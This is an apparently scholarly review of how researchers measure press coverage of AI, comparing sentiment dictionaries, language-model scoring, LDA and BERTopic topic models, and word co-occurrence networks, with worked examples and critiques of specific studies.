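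Ouchchy and colleagues found what looks like the reverse. They read their 254 articles themselves and classed 173 as balanced or neutral, 55 as critical and 26 as enthusiastic, so critical articles outnumbered enthusiastic ones by about two to one. The difference probably comes from the corpus and the definitions, and both results can be true of the same press. A search for "ethics" leaves out cheerful stories about chess programs and voice assistants. An article also counted as enthusiastic only if it discussed benefits and no drawbacks, a far stricter test than scoring just above the middle of a five-point scale. Even among the 39 articles on job losses and other economic effects, 33 were balanced or neutral.

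A finding that AI coverage is mostly positive also needs a comparison. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) used language models to score news about science in general and found that most of it was positive in all three set-ups tested. AI coverage may have been positive mainly because journalists wrote about AI as science. A fairer test would score AI articles and other articles with the same tool. It could use the GDELT Project's *GEG*, which offers scores from Google's tool for 103 million English-language news articles from 2016 to 2019.

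### The turn to criticism

Some fears grew despite the overall optimism. In the *New York Times*, the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Worry about AI without ethics also grew. The view that AI would take jobs became much more common, while the view that it would make work easier declined. The worry that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988.

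The figure for loss of control is based on only 231 mentions in 30 years, and Fast and Horvitz accepted a mention if a single worker had ticked the box. They had tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, where 81% of the paragraphs it selected were right. Requiring two ticks raised this to 100% but missed 41% of the genuine cases that at least one worker had spotted.

So loose a rule probably did not produce a false increase, because steady errors make a rise look proportionally smaller. Suppose the fear really rose from 1% of articles to 4%, and stray ticks added half a percentage point in every period. The measured figures would be 1.5% and 4.5%, so a fourfold rise would look like a threefold one. The small numbers are a bigger problem, because the 1980s figure depends on so few articles that a handful more or fewer would change the multiple. Fast and Horvitz also found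 a similar trend on the forum site Reddit, which lends the result some support. They trained a classifier on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence".

The main evidence for the years after 2016 comes from Nguyen and Hekman, who found more references to risk and a more critical tone. They measured tone with latent semantic scaling. The researcher supplies positive and negative seed words, the software estimates how closely other words in the corpus resemble each group in usage, and each article's score depends on the words it contains. The *New York Times* averaged −0.15, the *Guardian* −0.02, *Wired* +0.08 and *Gizmodo* +0.32. These gaps are modest, since scores within each outlet typically varied by about 1 in either direction. The overall average, weighted by number of articles, is about 0.06. An average near zero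 and a spread near 1 would be expected if the software had centred the scores on this corpus. If it did, zero means "average for these articles", and the scores cannot show whether coverage was positive or negative overall.

Longer articles could also have caused the increase in risk references. The average article in the sample grew from 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020, and a longer article has more chances to include a listed word. If 40% of articles of the earlier length contain at least one risk term, and journalists keep using such terms at the same rate per word, the share at the later length would be 1 − 0.6^1.39, or about 51%. That is an 11-point increase with no change in how much weight writers give to risk. Counting risk terms per thousand words would remove most of the effect.

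*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines in popular American outlets grew more negative between 2000 and 2019, with more anger, fear and sadness and fewer neutral headlines. This broader trend may explain some of the increase in negative coverage of AI.

By contrast, that baseline supports claims about partisan differences. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* were more critical than the two technology sites because they lean left. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a larger study with a similar result, which used LIWC, a commercial word-counting program, to measure the balance of positive and negative emotional words in 7,840 articles from May 2019 to May 2021. The headline study, however, found right-leaning outlets more negative on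 average throughout its period. If left-leaning outlets were harsher about AI but milder in general, their attitude to AI or to technology companies is a better explanation than a general tendency to be negative, though tone may differ between headlines and full articles.

### A dictionary finds only the risks on its list

To measure specific risks, Nguyen and Hekman read 180 articles, settled on four "data risks" and listed phrases that signal each one.

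| Risk | Examples of listed terms | Articles | Share of all 3,098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | discrimination, racism, sexism | 931 | 30% |
| Surveillance | privacy, privacy intrusion | 756 | 24% |
| Cyber-crime and cyber-war | cyber-attack, cyber-crime | 621 | 20% |
| Information disorder | fake news, misinformation | 279 | 9% |

Just over half of the articles mentioned at least one of the four risks. (The paper gives the total as both 54.9% and 1,761 articles, but 54.9% of 3,098 is 1,701.) The paper's chart shows bias at 56.2% because it counts only the articles that mention at least one of the four risks. A reader who misses this would think bias was mentioned nearly twice as often as it was.

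Bias came first among the dictionary's four headings, but none covered job loss or extinction. An article predicting mass unemployment would be counted as mentioning no risk unless it also used a listed term such as "privacy" or "racism". Yet when Nguyen and Hekman separately grouped the articles by vocabulary, they found a cluster of 93 on the automation of labour, so the corpus did cover the subject.

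The list that Fast and Horvitz gave their crowd workers has nearly the opposite gaps. It included loss of control, lost jobs, military uses and a harmful "singularity", but not privacy, biased algorithms or misinformation. Fast and Horvitz reported growing fear of losing control and the other study reported that bias was the leading risk, but because of the gaps in their lists, neither could have made the other's finding. The apparent shift from fear of runaway machines in 2016 to concern about bias by 2021 may therefore come from the difference between the two lists.

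Ouchchy and colleagues came closer to deriving their categories from the articles. They coded whatever ethical issues they found, 75 in all, and grouped them afterwards. Prejudice came up 57 times, privacy 55, transparency 45, job loss and economic impact 39, weaponisation 29, deliberate abuse of AI 27 and safety 19. Extinction is not among the ten most common issues. These counts are the best evidence from these studies of how the concerns ranked, but they cover only articles about ethics and stop in 2018. A search for ethics articles is also probably more likely to find coverage of prejudice than of, say, redundancies at a car plant.

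Listed words also match articles on other subjects. In Nguyen and Hekman's results, 61 of the 110 articles in the AI weapons cluster counted as mentioning data bias, more than in any other cluster except governance. That seems high for stories about drones and autonomous guns, possibly because "discrimination" is on the list, and lawyers and campaigners ask whether such weapons can discriminate between soldiers and civilians. Two people checked the software by coding 210 random articles and agreed with it about 90% of the time, but a random sample of that size would contain only seven or eight articles about weapons, too few to reveal an error confined to them. Reading the 61 articles would be a quick way to find out.

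Paraphrase causes the opposite error, because dictionaries miss passages that use none of their terms. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), a study of French headlines, used 219 terms to find mentions of 12 social groups and matched 134,046 headlines, 14.9% of its corpus. It says that the list misses indirect references by design. For AI, "software that could slip its leash" expresses a fear of losing control without using any obvious search term. Dictionaries probably undercount extinction more than surveillance, because writers can describe vague or speculative dangers in many ways, whereas the word "privacy" is hard to avoid in a story about privacy.

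### How accurate sentiment tools are

*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes, 2021) is the most thorough test of tone measurement in news. It compared trained coders, crowd workers, numerous dictionaries and several kinds of machine learning on headlines about the Dutch economy. The published data set, *ecosent*, contains 6,322 headlines labelled −1, 0 or +1. Trained coders and crowd workers did best. Machine learning, especially deep learning, came next and clearly beat the dictionaries, none of which came close to acceptable validity.

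Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020) found in *What's the Tone?* that ready-made tools agreed little with each other on Dutch economic news and were mostly unreliable, and that a short word list written for the subject did no worse than the large general ones. This disagreement matters because the choice of tool can change a study's conclusion, as Chan and colleagues showed by computing 37 dictionary-based scores for a single news corpus. A researcher who tried several tools and reported only the most striking result would mislead readers without altering any data.

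For English, *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) compares older results with those of language models, using figures from *New York Times* coverage of the American economy. Accuracy is the share of texts whose label matches the one human coders gave.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best dictionary (original study) | 60.5% |
| Machine-learning model (original study) | 71% |
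| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 82% |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 87% |

Errors of this size make a trend look smaller than it is. Suppose articles are either positive or negative, a tool labels a fraction *a* of each kind correctly, and the true share of positive articles is *p*. The measured share is then *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*), or (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*p*, so any real change is multiplied by 2*a* − 1. At the dictionary's 60.5% accuracy, this factor is 0.21, and a fall of ten percentage points in positive coverage is measured as a fall of about two. At 87% accuracy, it is measured as a fall of more than seven.

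If its errors stay constant, a bad tool tends to miss trends, and a trend it does detect may be larger than it looks. But errors may change over time. When AI coverage moves from chess to cancer screening and cyber-security, articles use more of the words the dictionary lists as negative, and the sentiment score falls even if journalists are as enthusiastic as before. This can create a false trend, which is a real danger in studying AI because its uses changed so much between 2010 and 2021.

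Language models have removed much of the first problem. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and more recent work suggests that people are no longer clearly better at the task. *Trends in the psychedelic renaissance*, a 2026 study of news about psychedelic drugs, compared a language model's scores on a 100-point scale with those of 29 human raters. The model's scores correlated highly with the raters' average, and the model was substantially more consistent than they were. This literature contains no such test on AI news, but nothing about the subject suggests a model would do much worse.

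The scores still depend on the prompt and the model. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, GPT-4o-mini classed more science articles as positive when the prompt did not define positive, negative and neutral. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), which used sentiment scores from a Llama model without any human check, warns that the direction and size of such scores depend on the annotator. Researchers should therefore use one model and one prompt for all years, and rescore old articles when they change either.

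### Which findings hold up

The surge in coverage is well supported because it appears in several corpora and counting articles requires no judgement about tone. The reported dates differ, from 2009 in the *New York Times* to about 2017 for existential risk, but each refers to a different kind of article.

We can also be fairly confident that the press was not generally hostile to AI, at least up to 2018. Google's model and crowd workers reading the *New York Times* reached compatible conclusions by very different methods, neither of which has the faults of word lists. The claim that coverage was mostly positive is less certain for the later years and does not hold for articles about ethics.

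Coverage of AI probably did become more critical, since human readers found that specific fears grew up to 2016 and that critical ethics articles outnumbered enthusiastic ones in 2017 and 2018. The size of the change is unknown. The evidence in these studies for 2019 to 2021 comes mainly from Nguyen and Hekman's automated scores and risk terms, which longer articles and a gloomier press could both have affected. Only Nerlich's study covers the period from June 2021 to the release of ChatGPT, and it counts a single phrase rather than measuring tone. These studies alone cannot establish that coverage grew steadily more negative up to the end of 2022.

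## Topic models of AI news

A topic model groups words that tend to appear together into themes, which a researcher then names. Unlike a dictionary, it can find concerns that nobody thought to list beforehand. Researchers have fitted topic models to parliamentary debates and hearings, and have used one to build a financial index of AI risk. When analysts use one to rank worries about AI by how much news coverage they get, the ranking can change depending on how many themes they choose or what they call them.

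### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The classic method is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over words, meaning that every word in the vocabulary has a probability. In a topic about regulation, "rules" might have a probability of 3%, "senate" 1% and "guitar" almost zero. A document is a mixture of topics, so an article might be 70% regulation and 30% jobs.

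LDA assumes that a writer produces each word by picking a topic from the article's mixture and then picking a word from that topic. Nobody writes this way, but the assumption lets the software work backwards from the words to the topics. A common version does it like this:

1. The analyst sets the number of topics, usually written K. Two further settings control how many topics the software expects in a document and how many words it expects in a topic.
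2. The software assigns every word in every article to one of the K topics at random.
3. It then reconsiders the words one at a time, favouring topics that are already common in the same article and in which the same word is already common.
4. It repeats this until the assignments settle down, which can take thousands of rounds.
5. It counts the results. The proportion of an article's words in each topic gives the article's mixture, and the most frequent words in a topic describe the topic.

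For step 3, suppose the word is "risk", and that 12 of the other words in the article belong to topic A and 4 to topic B. Across the corpus, "risk" makes up 2% of the words in topic A and 1% of those in topic B. The weights are 12 × 2 = 24 for topic A and 4 × 1 = 4 for topic B. Apart from small corrections from the settings in step 1, the software chooses topic A with a probability of 24/28, or 86%.

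Topic-modeling software produces numbered lists of words without using their meanings. A person then decides what each list is about, for example that topic 9 is about laws and regulations.

### Five headlines with two topics or three

The choice of K matters most for small themes. Here are five invented headlines:

1. Senate weighs AI safety rules
2. Extinction threat spurs new AI safety rules
3. How real is the AI extinction threat?
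4. AI comes for office jobs
5. Which office jobs can AI do?

To keep the example small, suppose that cleaning leaves only six different words: safety, rules, extinction, threat, office and jobs. The best-fitting topics are then these:

| | With two topics | With three topics |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A | safety, rules, extinction, threat (67% of all words) | safety, rules (33%) |
| Topic B | office, jobs (33%) | extinction, threat (33%) |
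| Topic C | | office, jobs (33%) |

With two topics, an analyst would probably label topic A "regulation" and report that it gets twice as much coverage as jobs. Extinction would not appear in the results. With three topics, extinction has its own topic, headline 2 is half regulation and half extinction, and the three concerns get equal coverage.

The fit of the model cannot show which result is right, because adding topics almost always improves it. In the simplest form of the model, which leaves out the expectations set in step 1, the words of these headlines are 16 times more probable with three topics than with two, but this is weak evidence that the coverage has three themes.

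The random start can also affect the result. If headline 5 is replaced with "EU agrees AI safety rules", a two-topic model of the same six words has two solutions that fit almost equally well. One still combines regulation and extinction in a topic with 83% of the words and leaves jobs with 17%. The other puts "safety" and "rules" in one topic and "extinction", "threat", "office" and "jobs" in the other, with half of the words in each. The second solution makes the words about 15% more probable, but software that improves its answer step by step can get stuck at either. An analyst who gets the first will report no extinction theme, while one who gets the second will see "extinction" and "threat" at the top of a topic that makes up half the coverage, and may not notice jobs.

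### How BERTopic works

BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022, takes some account of meaning. It has four steps.

1. **Embed.** A language model turns each text into a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Machines could wipe us out" and "AI may end humanity" should end up close together although they share no words.
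2. **Reduce.** Another algorithm compresses each list to a handful of numbers while keeping neighbours close, because clustering works poorly with hundreds of dimensions.
3. **Cluster.** The software groups texts that lie near each other. Some clustering methods place every text in a group, and others leave out texts that fit nowhere.
4. **Label.** For each cluster, the software ranks words that are frequent there and rare elsewhere.

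The score in the last step is *f* × log(1 + *A*/*F*), where *f* is how often the word occurs in the cluster, *F* is how often it occurs in all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose *A* is 10,000. If "extinction" occurs 50 times in a cluster and 60 times overall, its score is 50 × log(167.7), or about 256. If "AI" occurs 500 times in the cluster and 20,000 times overall, its score is 500 × log(1.5), or about 203. "Extinction" therefore ranks above "AI", although "AI" is ten times as common in the cluster.

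LDA can divide an article among several topics, whereas BERTopic normally puts each text in one. An article that reports a warning about extinction and calls for licences would normally count towards only one topic in BERTopic. A topic's share is usually a share of the words in LDA and a share of the texts in BERTopic.

### Where business, regulation, jobs and extinction rank

*Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News* (Xian, Li and colleagues) applied BERTopic to articles about large language models from 703 outlets. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) used LDA on ten technology sites, including TechCrunch, *Wired* and The Verge. *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) used LDA on four Chilean newspapers. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*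 (Kim and Jung, 2025) used BERTopic to compare Korean news about generative AI with readers' comments on the articles.

| Study | Texts | Period | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 articles | January 2018 to November 2023 | 100 clusters, merged by hand into 10 topics |
| *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* | 22,230 articles | 2006 to July 2024 | 12, 14 and 14 in three separate periods |
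| Valderrama Barragán and colleagues | 6,784 articles | 2008 to 2023 | 30 |
| Kim and Jung | 56,468 articles, split into 1.78 million sentences, and 46,662 comments | January 2023 to June 2024 | At most 60 for each |

Three of the studies give enough detail to compare ranks. The percentages for the global English-language corpus come from its article counts. (The paper itself gives labour as 10%, but 1,925 articles are 8% of the total.)

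| Corpus | Business | Regulation | Jobs | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global English-language news | Corporate technology 1st (19%), business 3rd (13%) | 2nd, together with security (16%) | 5th (8%) | No topic |
| Chilean newspapers | Investment joint 1st (3.9%) | Laws and regulations joint 6th (3.5%) | Automation of labour joint 15th (3.3%) | No topic |
| Korean news | Enterprise business 1st (3.4%) | Outside the top six | Outside the top six | Outside the top six |
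| Korean comments | Short selling of shares 1st (8.1%) | Game regulation 4th (3.0%) | Outside the top six | Outside the top six |

After ChatGPT's release, "business and investment" was the most frequent topic on the technology sites, and "governance and regulation" had become one of the most frequent.

Business or industry is the largest topic in every study, and the studies differ so much in method and country that the model settings probably don't explain this. Its lead still depends partly on the sources. Xian and colleagues included 3,076 items from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases that companies write to promote their products. Corporate technology leads regulation and security by only 767 articles, so leaving out the press releases could well reverse the order. Among the technology sites, TechCrunch supplied the most articles. The 50 most common words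 in the investment topic for 2016 to 2022 include "startup", "funding" and "techcrunch", so the topic probably reflects TechCrunch's speciality to some extent.

The Chilean figures need even more care because all 30 topics have shares between 2.8% and 3.9%, close to the 3.3% each would have if they were equal. Valderrama Barragán and colleagues sorted the topics into larger groups, and the seven topics in the industry group make up about 24% of the corpus. Seven equal topics would make up 23%, so the group is large almost entirely because it contains many topics. A model that split industry into four topics would have made it look much smaller. Two topics that the team could not interpret account for 6.8% of the corpus, slightly more than the two about work.

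#### Regulation against jobs

Regulation is most prominent in the global corpus, but the topic there is broader than its name suggests. Xian and colleagues define "regulation and security" as the risks, ethical issues and policies of AI. Its clusters include one about Congress, one about the European Union's AI Act and others about cyberattacks and phishing, so the topic combines a remedy for AI's harms with one of those harms, misuse. Splitting its 4,031 articles evenly into two topics would have put regulation fourth, behind education and only just ahead of jobs. Merging corporate technology, business and finance would have given industry a 36% share and made regulation look minor. Two authors labelled each cluster and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, but they chose from the same list of ten topics, so their agreement does not show that the list was the right one.

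In Chilean AI news, whether regulation or jobs ranks higher depends on the measure. "Laws and regulations" has a higher average share than "automation of labour" (3.5% to 3.3%), but automation is the largest topic in more articles (235 to 216). Average share includes articles in which a topic is only a small part, while the second measure counts only those in which it is the largest.

Valderrama Barragán and colleagues also found that automation of labour has been the main topic less often since 2019. Some of this decline could reflect a change in sources rather than Chilean journalists losing interest in job losses. Until December 2019 the corpus contained only *El Mercurio*, and the other three newspapers, one of them a financial daily, entered it just as the decline began.

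The Korean topics provide little information about particular risks. The six largest news topics account for only 12% of the sentences and cover companies, robots, Microsoft's Copilot and similar products, chipmakers and two aspects of the stock market. There were at most 60 topics, and none of the others was larger than the sixth, so the model must have left at least a fifth of the sentences without a topic. The "game regulation" topic in the comments is mostly about games, comics and copyright, so it is weak evidence that readers wanted AI laws.

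Kim and Jung added a second measure because the topics could not show how the public saw risk. They took 22 risks from an earlier study of government guidelines, turned each risk's name and definition into a vector, and calculated its cosine similarity to the topic vectors. The score is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Cybersecurity scored highest in the news (0.576), followed by misuse (0.558). In the comments, misuse (0.507) was barely ahead of industry disruption (0.506), and the labour market came fourth (0.483).

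These scores measure similarity in wording, so they cannot show how many people mentioned a risk. Kim and Jung treat only scores of at least 0.5 as meaningful. The labour market scores below that, yet they conclude that the public amplified concern about it. The list of 22 risks does not include extinction, and some of its labels are slightly misleading. "Misuse" covers plagiarism, cheating and unequal access to AI. "Governance" covers problems with human control over AI, so it is closer to a harm than to a remedy.

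#### Why extinction has no topic

None of these four studies reports a topic for extinction, but the subject appeared in at least some of the coverage. Xian and colleagues give the example of a *Wall Street Journal* headline about how worried people should be about AI's threat to humanity. The 24,827 articles were divided into 100 clusters, an average of about 250 per cluster, so a concern that dominated only 100 articles would probably have shared a cluster with something else.

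In the Chilean study, data cleaning may have removed words for extinction before the model ran. Valderrama Barragán and colleagues deleted every term that appeared in fewer than 1% of the 6,784 articles, which left a vocabulary of 3,192 terms. Any word for extinction had to appear in at least 68 articles to be kept. This filtering is standard practice and makes topics easier to read, but it also makes rare concerns harder to detect.

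The Korean comments show that a topic model can group fears about AI under an unrelated label. One reader called ChatGPT a human-made disaster and was reminded of the film *Terminator*, in which machines overpower people. Another predicted that AI would take simple office work. Kim and Jung give both comments as examples of the topic "cryptocurrencies and damages". The software may have put them there because the topic's keywords include "disaster" and "bank", and the second comment mentions banks. Anyone who counted the whole topic as worry about cryptocurrency would miscount both comments.

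A model with more topics does include one on extinction. Anthis and colleagues used a method called discourse atoms, which represents each word as a vector and then finds a small set of vectors that can be combined to approximate all the others. Each vector in this set is a topic, described by the words nearest to it. Anthis and colleagues report that the method can produce 100 or 200 topics that still make sense, whereas LDA usually loses coherence after 10 to 20. The Chilean team would presumably disagree, since it judged 30 LDA topics the most coherent choice. In 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, Anthis and colleagues found a topic whose nearest words are "take_over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe_out", which they reasonably labelled "Existential Risk". Job replacement is a topic in both the posts and the newspapers.

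Their newspaper corpus also has a topic they called "X-risk Campaigns" (x-risk is short for existential risk), but this label is more doubtful. The nearest words include "doomsday", but also "campaign_to_stop" and "autonomous_weapons", which suggest the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on such weapons. Someone else might have labelled the topic "weapons", and the newspapers would then seem to have no topic about existential risk.

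### Do the topics make sense?

Topic models have no correct answer to be compared against, so researchers long judged them by how well they predicted words in articles not used to fit them. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested whether better predictions meant better topics. They fitted three kinds of model, including LDA, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, and gave crowd workers two tasks.

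In the word intrusion task, workers saw a topic's five most probable words and one word from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. The odd word is easy to spot if the topic is coherent. One *New York Times* topic had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight workers picked "taxis", although the model had put it in the topic. In the topic intrusion task, workers saw the start of an article with four topics and had to find the one that did not belong. They agreed with the models on narrow subjects such as the Lindy Hop, a dance, and much less on the Wikipedia article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. General articles about AI are probably more like "Book".

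The model that usually predicted best did worst in tests with people, and better predictions often went with less understandable topics. Chang and colleagues did not test the coherence scores that later replaced prediction as a measure of topic quality. Those scores check whether a topic's top words tend to occur near each other in a large collection of text. The study of technology sites used one, called C_v, to choose its number of topics, but tried only values from 5 to 15, so it could not have found a theme that needed a model with 30 topics.

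Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared coherence scores with human judgement. They fitted LDA and two newer neural models to *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles, and had at least 15 crowd workers judge each topic. One of the neural models was clearly best on the usual score, but the human results were mixed. That model did better on word intrusion, while LDA did better when workers rated how closely the words were related. Across scores and tasks, the correlation with human judgement ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even the best scores showed a significant difference between models about a fifth of the time when people saw none.

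One problem with the automated scores is that they tend to be higher for topics with obscure words. A topic of stock-market abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr" scored very high, although people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. A topic with "medicare", "hospitals" and "uninsured" scored low, although 96% of workers found the intruder, a word that did not belong to the topic. Human tests also have problems. Only 23% found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "bath" and "taxes", although the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper printed property listings.

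Researchers can reasonably use coherence scores to discard bad models, but the scores are a weak reason for preferring 14 topics to 12. Even a perfectly coherent topic can have the wrong share of articles, because a list of words that belong together does not show that the software assigned the right articles to the topic.

### A topic is not a frame

A news frame, as Entman defined it, involves a problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A topic is a group of similar words or texts, and similar articles may make opposite claims. The Chilean topic on robotics contained headlines saying that robots would never surpass humans, as well as articles on whether they would. A rise in that topic would show that newspapers wrote more about the question, whichever answer they gave.

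Valderrama Barragán and colleagues found their topic model of little use for identifying frames or criticism, so they read articles closely and built a separate dictionary of critical issues. Even then, how often a term appeared could be misleading. The articles often mentioned "climate change", but mostly to present AI as a way to fight it rather than to raise concern about the energy AI uses.

Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic about the link between topics and frames. They call their topics "atomic frames" and argue that people combine them to make sense of AI. In their example, an entrepreneur might combine the topic of computer chips with that of a new industrial revolution, while a critic might combine it with fear. This is a sensible use of topics, but it means that the size of the chips topic doesn't show whether entrepreneurs or critics are winning the argument. Someone has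 to look at the texts to see which topics are combined.

### Checks that help

A researcher can test the effect of the random start by rerunning the model with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices. With 20 seeds and several values of K, the study could report how many runs produced an extinction topic and how much its share varied. Even specialists often omit such checks. Hoyle and colleagues found that, of 40 papers proposing new neural topic models, 11 reported repeated runs or significance tests, and 12 prepared their texts inconsistently across data sets.

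Building models from different texts is also a useful check on themes. Anthis and colleagues built further models from posts by unverified accounts and got similar results with more noise. A theme that recurs in this way is less likely to be an accident, though its label may still be wrong.

Reading articles helps researchers label topics, but the choice of articles matters. The Chilean team read the 30 articles most strongly associated with each topic. These show what a topic is about, but they are a poor test of its accuracy because the software is least likely to have misplaced the most typical articles. A random sample from each topic would be a harder test. Xian and colleagues read samples from their clusters and noticed that some clusters, especially the large ones, contained articles on different subjects.

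Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part in both years. They used early versions of their topic models to decide what to ask, and asked interviewees how the topics were related and how they had changed. From the texts and interviews, they identified three debates: whether experts should design AI from the top down or let abilities emerge from data, whether AI is a tool or something like a coworker, and whether to slow its development or speed it up.

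Some participants in the interview study connected AI's dangers with a need for regulation. One, identified as Sergio, said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely". A topic model would treat the word the same way whether it persuaded readers or put them off. The participants were people attending AI events on LinkedIn, and one researcher coded all the interviews. The interviews can help explain what a topic means to people in the field, but not how much newspaper readers worry about it.

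### What "governance is the largest topic" can mean

On its own, the claim that governance is the largest topic means that the model assigned more of the texts, or more of their words, to the topic labelled "governance" than to any other. It does not show that journalists care more about governance than about extinction or jobs. An article that calls for licences because of extinction risk may well be counted under governance, so more such articles would make that topic larger.

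Comparisons within one model can support stronger conclusions, because every group of texts is sorted into the same clusters with the same labels. In the global corpus, regulation and security made up 35% of Canadian articles, 31% of British ones and 22% of Australian ones, while American coverage had more about business, corporate technology and education. A faulty label would probably affect all these countries similarly, but the mix of outlets would affect them differently. Press releases, for example, made up nearly two fifths of the articles from American local and specialised sources. It is reasonable to conclude that British outlets in this corpus wrote relatively more about regulation and security, but showing that Britain was more worried about AI would need other evidence.

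Comparisons over time are safest when one model covers the whole period. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* fitted a new model for each of its three periods and matched topics with similar words. This allows new themes to appear, but the boundaries between topics can differ from one model to the next. The study reports that the popularity of the "natural language" topic rose by 226% between January and November 2022, and suggests ChatGPT as the cause. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November, and the third model also begins in that month, so the change of model could explain some of the rise. The same caution applies to the growth of the governance topic between the second and third periods, though the spread of AI legislation makes a real increase plausible.

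A topic model is more useful for finding articles than for ranking fears. A researcher could take the 4,031 articles on regulation and security, read a random 200 and note which harm each one cites as a reason for acting. If 40 cited extinction, the estimate for the whole topic would be about 800 articles, or 3% of the corpus, with a margin of error of roughly 220 articles. The researcher would also need to sample the other nine topics, since they may contain articles about extinction too.

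## Networks of words that appear together

To find out which dangers, victims and remedies writers mention together, researchers often build a semantic network. A topic model can show that a corpus contains themes about regulation, robots and jobs, but it reveals little about these combinations. A semantic network links terms that often co-occur, meaning that they appear in the same document, sentence or short window of words. If "extinction" often shares a sentence with "superintelligence" but almost never with "Facebook", the network links it only to "superintelligence".

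### From sentences to links

Studies differ in the details, but most follow these steps:

1. The researcher chooses the terms, either from a list drawn up beforehand or by having software extract frequent words and phrases. Merging variants such as "AI" and "artificial intelligence" is part of this step.
2. The researcher sets the window within which two terms count as appearing together. It can be a sentence, or a fixed number of tokens that slides through the text.
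3. Software counts the windows that contain each term and the windows that contain each pair.
4. It gives each link a weight, such as the number of shared windows, and deletes weak links. Otherwise nearly every term would have a link to every other.
5. It calculates each term's centrality, a measure of how well connected the term is.
6. It looks for clusters, which are groups of terms with many links among themselves and few to the rest.

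The choice of window can create or remove a link between words. Take this invented passage: "The minister promised new rules on facial recognition. Scientists had earlier warned of extinction." If the window is a sentence, "rules" is linked to "facial recognition" but not to "extinction". A sliding window of 15 words covers the whole passage and links all three, even though the minister's rules are not about extinction. *Language Networks* (2020), a practical guide, gives one to three words as the usual size. Studies of the AI debate use much wider windows because they are meant to find associated ideas rather than set phrases.

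Raw counts make common words look connected to everything. Many researchers therefore use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a score of how much more often two terms co-occur than chance predicts:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ] ÷ ( −ln p(x, y) )

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(x, y) is the share that contains both. The score is 1 if the terms only appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as they would by chance, and −1 if they never appear together.

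Suppose 10 out of 100 sentences contain "extinction". "AI" appears in 80 sentences, 8 of which also contain "extinction". Chance predicts 8, so the NPMI is 0. "Superintelligence" appears in 5 sentences, 4 of which also contain "extinction". Chance predicts 0.5 such sentences on average, so the pair is eight times as common as expected, and its NPMI is ln 8 ÷ ln 25, or about 0.65. "Superintelligence" therefore has the stronger link to "extinction", although it appears with it in half as many sentences as "AI" does.

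This is usually what a researcher wants, but it also means that if two words each occur only once in the corpus, and in the same sentence, their NPMI is 1, the maximum score.

### Well connected in two senses

Degree centrality is the number of links a term has, divided by the number of other terms. Eigenvector centrality also accounts for how well connected a term's neighbours are. To calculate it, the software gives every term the same score, then replaces each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores, rescales the results, and repeats these steps until the scores stop changing. If the links have weights, stronger links count for more.

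The two measures can rank terms in nearly opposite order. For example, a network of nine terms could link "regulation" to "privacy", "deepfakes", "extinction", "copyright" and "employment". The first four have no other links. "Employment", "finance", "education" and "health" are all linked to each other, perhaps because a law lists them in one sentence.

| Term | Links | Degree centrality | Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) |
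|---|---|---|---|
| regulation | 5 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| employment | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| finance, education, health | 3 each | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| privacy, deepfakes, extinction, copyright | 1 each | 0.13 | 0.17 |

"Regulation" has the most links, but "finance" has a higher eigenvector centrality because it belongs to a group of closely linked words. Neither number measures how often people used the words or how much they cared about them. For example, items in a list that a law repeats tend to have high eigenvector scores.

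### Robots and algorithms in the British and American press

*Robots vs algorithmes* (Crépel and Cardon, 2022) uses a network to map criticism of AI in the British and American press from 2015 to 2019. Crépel, Cardon and three colleagues had published a first version in 2021 as *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*. The corpus is the 29,342 articles from the English-language query described earlier. The yearly number of articles on AI and algorithms rose by 163% over the period, while the numbers on art, culture, the economy and technology in the same outlets stayed fairly level.

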